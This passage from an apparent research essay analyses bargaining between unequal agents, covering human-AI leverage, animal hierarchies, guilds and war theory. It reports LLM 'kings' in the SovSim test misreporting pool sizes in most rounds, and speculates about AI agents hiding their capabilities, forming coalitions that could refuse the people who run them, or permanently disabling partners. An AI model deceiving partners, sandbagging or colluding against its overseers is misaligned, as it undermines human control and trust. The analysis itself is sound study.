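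Yudkowsky accepts comparative advantage and gives an example in which one country is better than another at making both hot dogs and buns. Trade reduces the labour the more productive country needs from 26 hours to 25, and the labour the less productive country needs from 50 hours to 45. But the calculation assumes that both countries' workers will exist whether or not they trade. Horses also had a comparative advantage, but people stopped keeping most of them once their work was worth less than their feed. Similarly, European settlers could gain more by taking Native Americans' land than by trading for their labour.

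The same reasoning applies to sunlight. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. For an AI that could capture the Sun's entire output, leaving Earth its share would be like Bernard Arnault giving up $77 of a $170 billion fortune. He could afford it, but that is no reason to expect him to pay for something he doesn't want. People could buy the sunlight only if they could use it to make something worth more to the AI than what the AI could make with the same light.

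Smith already allows for much of this in the essay. Horses competed with motor vehicles for urban land and human care, and humans compete with AI for energy. Smith writes that if turning energy into computing power became easy enough, starving people to run more AI could make economic sense. Smith expects other bottlenecks in chipmaking to prevent this, and governments to step in if they don't. In a 2026 repost of the essay, Smith calls for laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy people need.

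When energy is the limit, Smith relies on laws rather than trade to protect the weaker side. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less about economics than about whether anything would stop the stronger side from taking a resource both need.

In the discussion under *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024), Matthew Barnett is more hopeful about a stronger side that no longer needs the weaker one. Barnett argues that as humans lose influence, harming them becomes easier but also less useful. Hunter-gatherers rarely stand in the way of what anyone else wants, so most people have no reason to act against them. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disagreed with their policies would have a reason to act against them.

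Barnett raises the objection that people who have nothing against wild animals still destroy their habitats, because protecting the animals would be expensive. Barnett expects humans to do better than wild animals for three reasons. Humans can negotiate and make agreements, they may be able to enhance their own abilities, and AI systems may adopt a norm against harming weaker agents because each system expects to be overtaken one day.

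The researcher Steven Byrnes replies that negotiation may amount to extortion. AI systems that could take everything humans own might offer to take slightly less if nobody resisted, and their offers would get worse as humans became weaker. Barnett answers that even then humans would probably be better off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much wealth.

Barnett's argument is more convincing about deliberate attacks than about competition for resources. In the copying example, a weak agent that occupies 10 units of compute threatens no one, but the strong agent could do 30 tasks with those units. A strong agent that always wants more tasks done has a reason to take them, while one that needs only enough compute to finish one report can leave them alone.

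### A model of leverage

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, also studies humans and AI, using a mathematical model to find when a stronger party's need for a weaker one keeps the weaker one better off. Mutualism is the biologists' term for a relationship that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other. A bargain guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which can be lower than what it would have without the other, as with the weak agent that accepts 15 after making 20 alone.

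In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, with a share *x* going to humans and 1 − *x* to the AI. The AI has capability κ and produces κ per unit of resources, as long as humans get at least *x*_min, the share needed to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If humans get less, the AI produces only a fraction θ of what it otherwise would. θ measures the AI's independence from humans. At θ = 0 the AI produces nothing without them, and at θ = 1 it produces just as much without them.

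Suppose the AI doesn't care what happens to humans. By cooperating it produces κ(1 − *x*), and by keeping all the resources and working without humans it produces κθ. It therefore gains from cooperation only if

*x* < 1 − θ.

Humans gain only if their share is larger than *x*_h, the share that makes them as well off as they were before AI. The first part of Mohseni's first theorem combines these conditions. Some division can benefit both sides if and only if

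θ < 1 − max(*x*_min, *x*_h).

Capability, κ, does not appear in this condition because it multiplies the AI's output by the same factor with or without humans. An AI a thousand times as productive would offer humans the same share if it needed them as much as before. Greater capability undermines the exchange only if it also makes the AI less dependent on humans.

In Mohseni's main example, AI makes resources three times as productive in human hands, so humans need a third of them to be as well off as before (*x*_h = 1/3), while *x*_min is only 0.05. If θ is 0.5, the AI will give up to half of the resources, and any share between a third and a half benefits both sides. If θ is 0.8, the AI will give at most a fifth, which is too little. If resources became ten times as productive, humans would need only a tenth, and exchange could benefit both sides until θ reached 0.9. At θ = 1, exchange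 can't benefit both sides however little humans need.

**The cost of conflict.** The second part of the theorem adds the harm that humans can do to the AI if bargaining fails. Mohseni measures this harm as γ, a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources and full human cooperation. The AI now prefers an agreement to conflict only if humans' share is below

1 − θ + γ.

Humans thus have two sources of leverage, the AI's need for them (1 − θ) and the damage they can do (γ). The sum of these must exceed the share that humans need. With θ at 0.8 and γ at 0.2, the AI will give up to 0.4 of the resources, which is enough. But if humans get more than a third, the AI keeps less than 0.67 of what it could produce at full strength, compared with 0.8 if humans had never been there. The arrangement isn't a mutualism, because the AI gives up some of the resources to avoid harm.

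Because γ is a fraction of what the AI can produce, it shrinks as the AI becomes more productive. If humans can destroy 20 units of output, γ is 0.2 for an AI that can produce 100 units and 0.02 for one that can produce 1,000. To have the same leverage over the more productive AI, humans would have to be able to destroy 200 units.

Enough leverage makes a good outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. Mohseni also lets the two sides differ in bargaining power, which includes advantages such as patience and speed. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power gives humans only what it takes to keep them working or what they would have after a conflict, whichever is more. Across 16,384 parameter combinations, exchange could benefit both sides in 62.3%, but the bargain did so in only 36.8%. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and aren't probabilities.

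If several AIs compete for human help, they will raise their offers to a share of 1 − θ and no further. If several identical groups of humans can supply the same help, they undercut each other until each gets only its disagreement payoff, however much the AI needs the help. A group therefore has leverage only if the AI can't get the same help from another group.

When humans have no leverage left, they stay better off only if the AI cares about them. In the example where humans need a third of the resources, a fully independent AI would have to give human welfare a weight (out of 1) of more than about 0.35 if κ = 1, and more than 0.98 if κ = 100. The exact values depend on the units used for the two payoffs, and the increase assumes that a more capable AI values each extra unit of resources more. An AI with a limited goal would need to care much less. Either way, the help would be charity,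 since humans would be giving nothing that the AI needed.

Mohseni agrees with Barnett that an AI that wants nothing humans have could leave them as they were. Humans would lose only the partnership. But if the AI outbid them for land, energy and materials, they could lose a lot without being attacked.

Mohseni assumes that AI becomes more independent of humans as its capability increases. The theorem doesn't prove this, and Mohseni acknowledges that people might continually find new work that AI needs. Separate parts of the argument cover how the bargain changes during the transition and which AI variants spread.

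### From humans and AI to weak and strong agents

The core of the theorem also applies to two AI agents, because its algebra doesn't require the weaker party to be human. In the opening example, the strong agent can make 70 alone and 100 with help, so its independence is 0.7 and it will give up at most 30. The weak agent needs more than 20 to be better off than it would be alone. A deal can benefit both, but if the strong agent can reduce the weak agent's disagreement point to 0, the weak agent gets only 15.

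To get back to 20, the weak agent must be able to reduce the strong agent's payoff by 10 if talks fail. The disagreement points are then 60 and 0, and the split is 80 and 20. If the strong agent later learns to make 85 alone, it will give up at most 15 for the weak agent's help, so the weak agent can get more than 20 only through its ability to do harm.

Weak agents are usually easier to replace than people. Thousands of copies of a small model offer exactly the same skill, so Mohseni's result about identical suppliers applies to them almost literally, unless one owner controls all the copies and no other company sells a similar model.

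The strong agent may also be independent of the weak one from the start. AI developers have long needed human workers, but a strong model can usually do a weaker model's general work from the day it is released. It may still depend on the weak agent to save compute, to use hardware that can't run a larger model, or to get access to data and accounts. Becoming more capable in general does not directly remove these needs. A weak agent that controls access to a database may keep its leverage longer than one that sells programming work, as long as its partner can't get the data another way.

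Some parts of the model fit AI agents less well than humans. Humans need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far. A small AI agent may need very little compute, so a tiny share of the resources could leave it as well off as before. The meaning of "before" is also less clear for an agent that has never worked alone. The natural measure is what it could achieve for its owner without the stronger agent.

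The model also assumes that resources one side gets are unavailable to the other. This holds for two agents that share a fixed compute budget, but less so for agents whose owners pay for separate servers. Those owners may still compete for the same chips and electricity, which raises the price of both. Two agents that work for the same user may have little to bargain over, because each gains whenever the user does.

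### Lasting relationships that rest on control

Some very unequal partners stay together for a long time. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply much of its energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Most of their genes moved to the nucleus of the host cell, which gave the host control over the mitochondria. Through domestication, people gained a similar influence over the breeding and care of animals and plants.

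Mohseni points out that these relationships last because the stronger side still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The weaker side can disappear once the stronger side no longer needs it. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had performed. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell sharply once people had tractors and motor vehicles.

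Control makes the partnership stable by removing much of the weaker side's ability to withhold help. When a farmer feeds a horse and gets work from it, both benefit. But the farmer also decides whether the horse breeds, what work it does and when it is no longer worth keeping, and the horse can't take its labour to another farm. The relationship can last without the horse having any influence over its terms.

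A small model that a company runs as part of a larger system is in much the same position. The company decides how many copies to run, what they do and whether to retrain them. The small model may remain in use for years because it does routine work with little compute, but the company can replace it when a larger model does the work more cheaply. A company has less control over an open-weight model that someone else published. It can stop using the model, but other people can keep running copies and offering the copies' work elsewhere.

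## Dominance hierarchies and coalitions of the weak

A small model that does routine work inside a company's system is part of a dominance hierarchy, as most social animals are. Both sides may benefit from the ranking, because fighting uses up time, energy and sometimes the thing they are fighting over. But a subordinate may give way only because it would lose, in which case its good behaviour isn't evidence of reciprocity. Weak parties can also act together, and a ruler who can defeat any one of them may be unable to defeat or replace them all.

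### Why unequal rivals fight less

Cant and Young (2013), in *Resolving social conflict among females without overt aggression*, describe a model in which two animals compete for a resource and the fighting destroys part of it. Suppose the strong one puts in effort *x* and the weak one puts in effort *y*. The strong one's share of what remains is

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*(*x* − *by*))).

Here *b* is how much a unit of the weak party's effort counts compared with a unit of the strong party's, and *d*, the decisiveness, is how much a small lead in effort changes the outcome.

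Suppose the resource is worth 1 and each unit of effort destroys one unit of it. If two unrelated equals don't fight, each gets half. A small effort ε by one animal would raise its share by *d*ε/4, but the damage to the resource would reduce the value of its half by ε/2. Peace therefore lasts if *d* is below 2.

Above that threshold, equals fight. If *d* is 3, each puts in a sixth, together they destroy a third of the resource, and each ends up with 0.33. If the weak animal's effort counts for only half as much (*b* = 0.5), it does best by not fighting. The strong one puts in about 0.15 and gets 0.52, while the weak one still gets 0.33, the same as it would against an equal. Cant and Young call this one-sided peace. In this illustrative example, inequality cuts the waste by more than half, and the strong animal gets everything saved.

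A hierarchy has this effect only if its members know their ranks. In a pack of free-ranging dogs, aggression was more frequent in the middle of the hierarchy, where ranks were hardest to predict, according to *Elevated aggression is associated with uncertainty*. AI agents could often judge each other's rank from public benchmark scores, unless one of them runs on an unreleased model.

### Fish that stop eating

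The coral-dwelling goby *Paragobiodon xanthosomus* lives in groups where size determines rank. The largest fish breed, and the others wait in a queue, each somewhat smaller than the one ahead. Dominant fish rarely evict others in the wild, so the size differences could mean that low-ranking fish get less food.

Cant describes two experiments that point to a hidden threat instead. Wong and colleagues first paired gobies of different sizes in the laboratory. The larger fish tolerated a much smaller one, but drove out its partner when the size difference was smaller than any seen in natural groups. It had good reason to, because larger fish paired with the largest subordinates were often evicted themselves. In the second experiment, which used intact groups, subordinates stopped eating as they approached the size at which eviction became likely.

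The threat of eviction works because an evicted goby has nowhere to go, and one that has grown too large can't easily shrink. An AI agent whose stronger partner controls its computing budget might have a similar reason to avoid looking like a rival, for instance by hiding how capable it has become.

### Why the same threat fails in mongooses

Banded mongooses evict each other often and violently, but the threat of eviction doesn't stop subordinate females from breeding. Cant, Hodge and colleagues (2010), in *Reproductive control via eviction (but not the threat of eviction)*, recorded 31 evictions in Uganda, in which older females drove out 186 females of breeding age. Evictions were more likely when many females could breed, and pregnant females were more likely to be evicted. But females were no less likely to breed when the group was crowded, and those that returned after an eviction bred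 as readily as before.

One reason is that a mongoose evicted for being pregnant can lose her litter and then rejoin the group. Of 32 females that were pregnant when evicted and later rejoined, 25 lost their litters before they returned. The other reason is that evictions are poorly targeted. Dominant females evicted an average of six others at a time, including some that weren't pregnant, so a female that held back from breeding could still be evicted.

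Cant and colleagues use a model with one dominant and two subordinates to show how quickly the threat of eviction weakens when the dominant may evict the wrong subordinate. In a simplified version, a subordinate gains 1 by breaking the rule and loses 3 if evicted. If either subordinate breaks the rule, the dominant evicts one of them. When there is only one offender, the dominant picks the right one three times in four.

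If its neighbour holds back, a subordinate that breaks the rule gains 1 and loses an average of 2.25, so it should hold back too. If its neighbour breaks the rule, holding back still carries a one-in-four chance of eviction, an average loss of 0.75. Breaking it too raises that chance to one in two but brings the gain of 1, for an average net loss of 0.5. Each subordinate therefore holds back only if it trusts the other to do so. If only rule-breakers were ever evicted, holding back would be better whatever the neighbour did.

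A ranking can make threats better targeted if each member watches only the one directly below it, as in the fish queues. A large AI model that supervises ten smaller ones and drops a few at random when a job fails is more like the mongooses. Its threat to drop models would work better if it recorded which model did which part of the job.

### How much of this is reciprocity

Dominant banded mongooses evict group members to get rid of competitors, which is neither reciprocity nor coercion into helping. Thompson, Marshall and colleagues (2016), in *Reproductive competition triggers mass eviction in cooperative banded mongooses*, analysed 47 evictions over 16 years. The number of breeding females predicted evictions well, while poor help with the previous litter did not.

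The best recent evidence on whether subordinates help so that they can stay in the group comes from anemonefish. Their larvae drift away after hatching, so group members are no more related than chance would predict, and the fish can't be helping to spread their family's genes. *Pay-to-stay drives the evolution of helping independent of kin selection* (Gaffney, Bartlett and Rueger, 2026) reports an experiment on 30 wild groups of three species in Papua New Guinea. The researchers held the highest-ranking subordinate in a clear box beside its anemone for about 25 minutes, so that the others could see it but it couldn't help maintain or defend the anemone.

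After the subordinate was released, dominant *Amphiprion perideraion* were about 78% more aggressive towards it than usual. In *A. percula*, aggression roughly doubled, but only if the subordinate was close in size to the fish above it. Subordinates that were close in size also made more submissive displays in both species. Staying small seems to be part of what subordinates do to be tolerated, so a fish that restrains its growth less has to work more or be more submissive. In the third species, *A. clarkii*, subordinates spent more time maintaining the anemone, and there was no clear rise in aggression. These fish can change groups more easily, which may make punishment less effective, but the study included only six groups.

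One way to test whether subordinates get something in return for their rent is to ask what would happen to them if the dominant fish disappeared. An anemonefish would move up the queue and eventually inherit the anemone. Its superiors mainly let it stay in a place it would be glad to have without them, which is closer to coercion than to reciprocity. The cichlids described earlier are a more mixed case, since small helpers need the group's protection. *Coercion promotes alloparental care in cooperative breeders* notes that dealings between unequal animals may combine exchange with coercion.

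Gaffney and colleagues likewise suspect that coercion alone is enough to make anemonefish help. They did not test whether subordinates that help more get more tolerance in return, which is what reciprocity would predict. Better alternatives don't always make subordinates less submissive. *Experimental manipulation of ecological constraints influences conflict but not cooperation* reports that offering humbug damselfish a vacant coral had no effect on their submissive or friendly behaviour.

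### Foragers who combine against would-be rulers

In all of these animal groups, subordinates face the dominant animal one at a time. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that human foragers reversed this arrangement. Many foraging bands have no chief who can give orders. In his view, some people in every band would like to dominate, but the rest combine to stop them. He calls the result a reverse dominance hierarchy.

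The group responds more harshly to worse offences. People first mock or criticise a man who boasts or gives orders, then ignore him. If he persists, they may shun him, move camp without him or, in extreme cases, kill him. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, people belittle a successful hunter's kill so that he doesn't come to think of himself as a chief. Weapons make it easier to restrain a strong man, because even a weak one can kill him in his sleep with a spear or a poisoned arrow.

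In the earlier example of one-sided punishment, one weak player couldn't deter the strong player from refusing to help, because refusing saved the strong player 1 and the weak player's strike took away only 0.5. Three weak players who all strike take away 1.5, which is enough. But each still loses 1 by striking, and the strong player can take 5 from anyone it hits back, so each would rather leave the striking to the others. Mockery and disobedience partly solve this problem because they take little effort and a whole camp can join in at once.

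Boehm's evidence comes mostly from recent societies, and the equality he describes often applied mainly to adult men. That equality also depends on no person being physically strong enough to be safe from the others, which may not be true of AI agents.

### The merchant guild

Traders in medieval Europe couldn't overpower a city's ruler, but they could stay away from the city. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) models when staying away protects them. In the model, a ruler taxes traders and promises to protect them and their goods. Protection is expensive, so the ruler is tempted to take the tax and leave some traders unprotected.

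The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from the original. Suppose *x* traders do business worth *x*(200 − *x*)/100 in a season. Business peaks at 100 when there are 100 traders, because any more get in each other's way. The ruler collects 0.3 in tax on each unit of business and spends 0.1 per unit on protection, which leaves 20 per season at that peak. The chance of another season, δ, is 0.9.

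Suppose first that a cheated trader leaves for good and nobody else reacts. Cheating one trader saves the ruler 0.1. The other 99 take over nearly all of that trader's business, so total trade falls only from 100 to 99.99. The ruler loses 0.002 per season, or 0.018 in all, which is less than a fifth of the gain. This doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because when a city has its ideal number of traders, the last one adds almost nothing, and one trader's threat to leave barely deters the ruler.

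Now suppose that all the traders leave if the ruler cheats any of them. Cheating one still saves 0.1, but the ruler then loses 20 in every later season, or 180 in all. Even cheating all 100 at once would save only 10. If τ is the tax and *c* the cost of protection per unit of business, the ruler stays honest when

δ ≥ *c*/τ,

which is one third here. This is the same condition as in the donation game between equals, with the tax as the ruler's benefit. Acting as a body, the traders have as much hold over the ruler as an equal partner would.

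A boycott can fail even if every trader knows about the cheating and wants one. A trader who breaks the boycott and returns to a nearly empty city does almost twice as much business as before. The ruler's promise to protect that trader is also believable, because a ruler with only ten traders would save 0.19 by cheating one and lose about 3.3 in future income. More traders can return for the same reasons, until there are 97 in the city. The ruler then earns 19.98 per season instead of 20, so the boycott has almost no effect.

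The traders therefore need an organisation that can punish members who break a boycott. Greif and colleagues argue that merchant guilds filled this role. When German towns cut off trade with Norway in 1284, Bremen refused to take part, and the other towns excluded it from their trading network. A guild can also benefit the ruler, because more traders will come if they trust that a boycott will protect them. This may help to explain why rulers granted guilds their privileges.

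The economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie disputes this account, arguing that guilds mainly kept out competitors and shared the profits with rulers. The two views are partly compatible, because an organisation strong enough to stop its members from trading during a boycott can also stop outsiders from trading at any time.

### AI agents under a boss or a king

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested what AI agents do when one member of a group has power over the rest. The test, SovSim, adapts a 2011 human experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker, in which four people shared a pool of $120 and played once. For every $3 a person took from the pool, they gained $1 and everyone's share shrank by 75 cents. Three "peasants" chose first and could each take up to $30. A "king" then saw what they had done and could take everything left.

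Across 19 groups, the kings took an average of $18.16. In another version, the peasants started with their own money and could contribute it to a common fund, and the kings took only $0.63. The players were anonymous and would not meet again, so the kings had nothing to gain by holding back. They may have acted out of reciprocity, feeling that they owed more to people who had given something up.

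SovSim repeats the game for up to 12 rounds. After each round, the money left in the pool doubles, up to $120, but if less than $12 remains, the pool is lost for good. Borah compared groups of four equals with groups that had a boss, who moved last but could take no more than $30, or a king, who had no limit. In a final version, the king could also lie to the peasants about the size of the pool. Each set-up had five runs per model. The table gives the percentage of runs that lasted all 12 rounds.

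| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all eleven models, survival fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie, an average drop of 64.9%. The larger the share of the remaining pool a leader took, the sooner the pool collapsed (*r* = −0.86). Some of that correlation follows from the rules, since a king who takes nearly everything ends the game immediately.

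Greed alone doesn't explain these collapses. Suppose each peasant takes $6, leaving $102. A king that takes it all gains $34 once. A king that takes $42 gains $29 every round, because the remaining $60 doubles back to $120. A selfish king that planned ahead would therefore preserve the pool until the last round. In the surviving runs that Borah shows for GPT-4o and o3, the kings did roughly this, taking little at first and a large share at the end. Many of the other kings failed to act on what they knew. When Borah asked six of the models to choose between taking everything and a sustainable plan, all of them answered correctly at least 92% of the time.

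The peasants' behaviour also changed, with GPT-5's subordinates taking more than a sustainable share in 8% of their turns under a boss and 64% under a king. They often reasoned that restraint was futile when the king could take whatever they left. They had no better response, because SovSim gave them no way to talk to each other, punish the king or refuse as a group.

Every agent in a run used the same model, so SovSim tests the power of a position and doesn't directly test differences in capability. The labels made little difference, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini behaved much the same when Borah called the king "Agent D". Several of the models are also well behind today's best. The result is most relevant to AI agents of unequal capability when the stronger one also moves last or controls what the others know. The kings in the table used that control to misreport the pool in 108 of 115 rounds,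 usually understating its size so that the peasants would take less.

### Rank and deference between language models

A ranking could also form if weaker models defer to stronger ones. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, had pairs of models rate film reviews from 0 to 1, see each other's rating, and then rate the same review again. A model counted as deferring if its second rating moved towards its partner's first. The more capable model was GPT-4.1 nano and the less capable one was GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each condition had about 500 trials.

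| Ranks assigned | GPT-4.1 nano deferred | GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano senior | 37% | 78% |
| Equal | 76% | 78% |
| None | 76% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo senior | 77% | 74% |

Barkett concludes that capability matters more than assigned rank, because the weaker model deferred about equally often whatever its rank. But the stronger model deferred just as often as the weaker one unless told it was senior. Without assigned ranks, each model saw only a number from its partner, which gave it little basis for judging the partner's ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo may just be easy to sway. Pairing it with a copy of itself would have tested this, but Barkett did not do so.

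Assigned rank had a clearer effect when both models were copies of GPT-4.1 nano. The "senior expert" deferred in 24% of trials and the "junior trainee" in 59%. But the models' instructions also specified whose judgment should count for more. In a pilot that described only the models' credentials, the gap was 6 percentage points and could have been due to chance. The junior model was probably following its instructions rather than responding to its partner's status.

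Agents can gain influence without any assigned rank. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a village of 18 agents that divided up work for 30 rounds. The agents that proposed the most plans had the most authority, and talking more or earning more made no reliable difference. The study measured authority by how often others adopted an agent's proposals, which may favour agents that make more proposals. Still, a fast agent that always proposes a plan first could end up in charge of a group without threatening or outperforming anyone.

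### What a coalition of weaker AI agents would need

None of these experiments let weak AI agents organise against a strong one. The guild model suggests they would first need a way to communicate that the strong agent doesn't control. On many teams, small models report only to the large model in charge, so each may have no information about how the large model treats the others. Like the peasants in SovSim, they would have to rely on its report of how much there was to share.

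They would also need a shared record of who cheated whom. A boycott based on rumour would punish honest partners, and a rival could start one with false complaints. A log that every agent can read and none can alter would help, if the members agree beforehand on what counts as cheating.

The hardest requirement is that no member can profit from a side deal. Suppose ten weak agents work for a strong one and demand 5 each per round. Their work is worth 100 together, so the strong agent would keep 50 if it agreed. If any six of them could produce 90, it could offer six of them 6 each, drop the rest and keep 54. If six could produce only 60, the same deal would leave it with 24, so it should settle with all ten. A strong agent can therefore break a coalition when the last few members add little output, just as a ruler can cheat the hundredth trader.

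The coalition can discourage its members from leaving if they also help each other. Suppose each gets help worth 2 per round from the other nine, in equal parts, and those who stay stop helping anyone who leaves. An agent that leaves alone gains 1 and loses 2. But if six leave together and keep helping each other, each loses only the help of the four who stay, worth about 0.89, which is slightly less than the 1 it gains. The strong agent should therefore make its offer to all six at once. The six may regret accepting, because the four without work will soon offer to replace them for less.

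Copies of one model that have the same owner avoid this problem, because the owner can order all of them to stop work, as a guild could order its members to stay away. Copies with different owners may still reason alike, which could sustain a boycott or lead every member to accept the same bribe. Owners may also be wary of such coalitions, because agents that can jointly refuse to work for a stronger agent could jointly refuse to work for the people who run them.

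A coalition can only combine leverage that its members already have. If the strong agent can do the work of all ten members itself with fewer resources, a refusal by all of them harms it no more than a refusal by one.

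## What changes when the gap grows quickly

Weak agents may lose whatever leverage they have, alone or in a coalition. Two agents with a large but steady capability gap can settle on unequal terms and expect to keep them, but if the gap is growing, they may be unable to sustain those terms a month later.

In the earlier example of the unequal donation game, W's help was worth 0.5 to S, δ was 0.9, and W gained 1.25 per round on the best terms S would offer. If nothing changes, those terms are worth 12.5 to W in total. Now suppose S improves so fast that W's help loses 5% of its value to S every round. That value falls to 0.257 after thirteen rounds and 0.244 after fourteen, just below the minimum needed to sustain the exchange. Even if S offers its best terms until then, W can expect only about 6.1 in total.

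Suppose an equal partner offers W a lasting exchange worth 0.8 per round, or 8 in total. W should refuse if S's lead is steady. If the lead is growing and the offer is about to expire, W should accept at once, even though S is still the better partner.

A decline of 5% per round is plausible for agents that trade weekly. The cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling by a factor of about 13 a year. If the help of an unchanging model loses value at the same rate, its value halves in a little over three months. That is about 14 rounds of weekly trade, but about 2,400 rounds of hourly trade, so the decline per round would be much smaller for agents that trade hourly.

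### The commitment problem

Once an agent is stronger, it may have no reason to keep the terms it agreed to when it was weaker. This commitment problem is best known as an explanation for war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argues that because fighting destroys lives and resources, some peaceful division would always leave both states better off than war. A rising state would promise to keep to such a division, but it will be able to demand more later, and no higher authority can hold it to its promise. The declining state may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

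In Fearon's account, a declining state may attack a rising rival because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the rival is stronger. This can happen even if neither state misjudges the other and the declining state doesn't expect to be attacked.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a condition for when this happens. Two sides divide a resource worth 1 in every round, and the whole stream is worth *B*. Instead of bargaining, either can use force, which destroys part of the resource. Let *M*_R be the total that the rising side can expect to secure by force, and *M*_D the total for the declining side. Bargaining breaks down if

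δ·*M*_R(next round) − *M*_R(now) > *B* − [*M*_R(now) + *M*_D(now)].

The left side measures how much the rising party's power grows in one round. The right side is what the two parties would save by not fighting.

Suppose δ is 0.9, so *B* is 10, and fighting destroys a fifth of everything. The rising side would win a fight with probability 0.3 today and 0.7 from the next round on. If the declining side fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6, and the rising side can expect 2.4. If the declining side waits, it can get at most 1 today. From the next round on, the rising side can secure 0.56 per round by force, which leaves at most 0.44 per round for the declining side. Waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.96, which is less than 5.6, so the declining side fights. In Powell's formula, the left side is 2.64 and the right side is 2.

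A permanent 60–40 split would give the declining side 6 and the rising side 4, more than either can expect from fighting today. But after one round the rising side could get 5.6 by force, so it would no longer accept 4.

The speed of a rise in power matters as well as its size. If the same rise were spread evenly over three rounds, the declining side could take everything during those rounds and 0.44 per round afterwards. That is worth about 5.9, so the declining side would do better to keep the peace.

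The theory leaves many wars unexplained. Fearon doubts that preventive motives alone caused the First World War. German leaders feared Russia's growing power in 1914, but they also seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that rising states should want peace while they grow, yet Germany and Japan entered the Second World War as weak, rising states.

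### When a weaker agent should break off early

The declining side in Powell's model gains by acting early because it can secure something it would lose by waiting. A weak agent in a simple exchange of favours often has nothing to secure by acting early. If the weak agent W would get nothing by leaving the strong agent S, W should accept S's help as long as the current terms are worth having, however bad they will soon become.

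An early break makes more sense if W's alternatives or leverage will soon disappear. Another partner may have room for W only this week, or S may be about to learn how to break into the database that W controls. This is an inference from Powell's model, which concerns states and political factions.

Sometimes helping the stronger side makes it even stronger. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede a few small islands near Leningrad, partly because its leaders expected Stalin to use them to press for more. An AI agent that hands over detailed records of how it does its job may face the same problem, because its partner's developer could train a replacement on them.

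Powell describes a model of such concessions in which each piece of territory improves its new owner's chances in a war. If the chances change smoothly, the two sides never fight. The rising side makes a series of demands, each as large as the other will accept. A sudden jump in those chances can cause a war, but if fighting destroys a fifth of what is at stake, the jump has to be about 25 percentage points. Slow growth may therefore keep the peace while the declining side loses almost everything. AI agents are more exposed to jumps than most states, because an owner can replace an agent's model overnight.

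A growing gap could also give the stronger agent a move that its partner can't retaliate against. Fearon compares this with two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Tit-for-tat can't protect them, however likely they are to meet again, because whoever is shot first will be dead and unable to retaliate. An agent that learns to disable its partner permanently in one step is in a similar position if it would gain more by doing so than by continuing to trade.

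### Cooperation with an end in sight

Even if neither agent can attack the other, a foreseeable end can undermine reciprocity. In the example with the 5% decline, W's help falls below 0.2 in the eighteenth round, and from then on no exchange can benefit both agents. In the seventeenth round, neither has any future cooperation to protect, so neither helps. That removes the reason to help in the sixteenth round, and the same argument applies to each earlier round. In theory, two agents that both foresee the decline never cooperate.

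This unravelling requires each agent to be sure that the other will reason the same way. Suppose W thinks S might return its help in the next round on the best terms from the earlier example. Today, W gains by helping if it is more than about 52% sure of this, even if it plans to stop straight afterwards. Twelve rounds from now, S's help will be worth so little that W would have to be 96% sure. Two agents that trust each other fairly well could therefore cooperate for a while, but would probably stop before the fourteenth round.

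An uncertain end does less damage. Suppose W's help keeps its value until S suddenly stops needing it, for instance because S's developer releases a better model. If the chance of this is *h* in every round, the effective continuation probability falls from δ to δ(1 − *h*). The table shows the effect in the earlier example, with δ = 0.9.

| Chance per round that S stops needing W | Effective δ | Lowest value of W's help at which exchange can last |
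|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 30% | 0.63 | just over 0.50 |

When W's help is worth 0.5, the exchange can survive any risk below about 30% per round that S will stop needing W. At 10%, this happens after ten rounds on average, sooner than the fourteenth round in the example of steady decline. Cooperation can still last because neither agent ever knows that it has reached the final round.

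### Treaties and battles in North America

Settlers and Native American nations dealt with each other for decades as the power gap between them widened. *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) treats each of their disputes over land as a choice between fighting and negotiating. *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, in The American Conservative, explains that the choice depends on how much each side would lose by fighting compared with negotiating, so better weapons on one side make a fight more likely.

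The broad pattern fits. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?*, a summary of the article, dates the end of the mostly peaceful period to about 1830.

Growing strength was one cause, and a change in who did the fighting was another. Settlers who wanted land once had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. After the United States built up a standing army during the Mexican War of the 1840s, soldiers could fight for them. An AI agent might likewise become more willing to start a conflict if its owner bears the losses.

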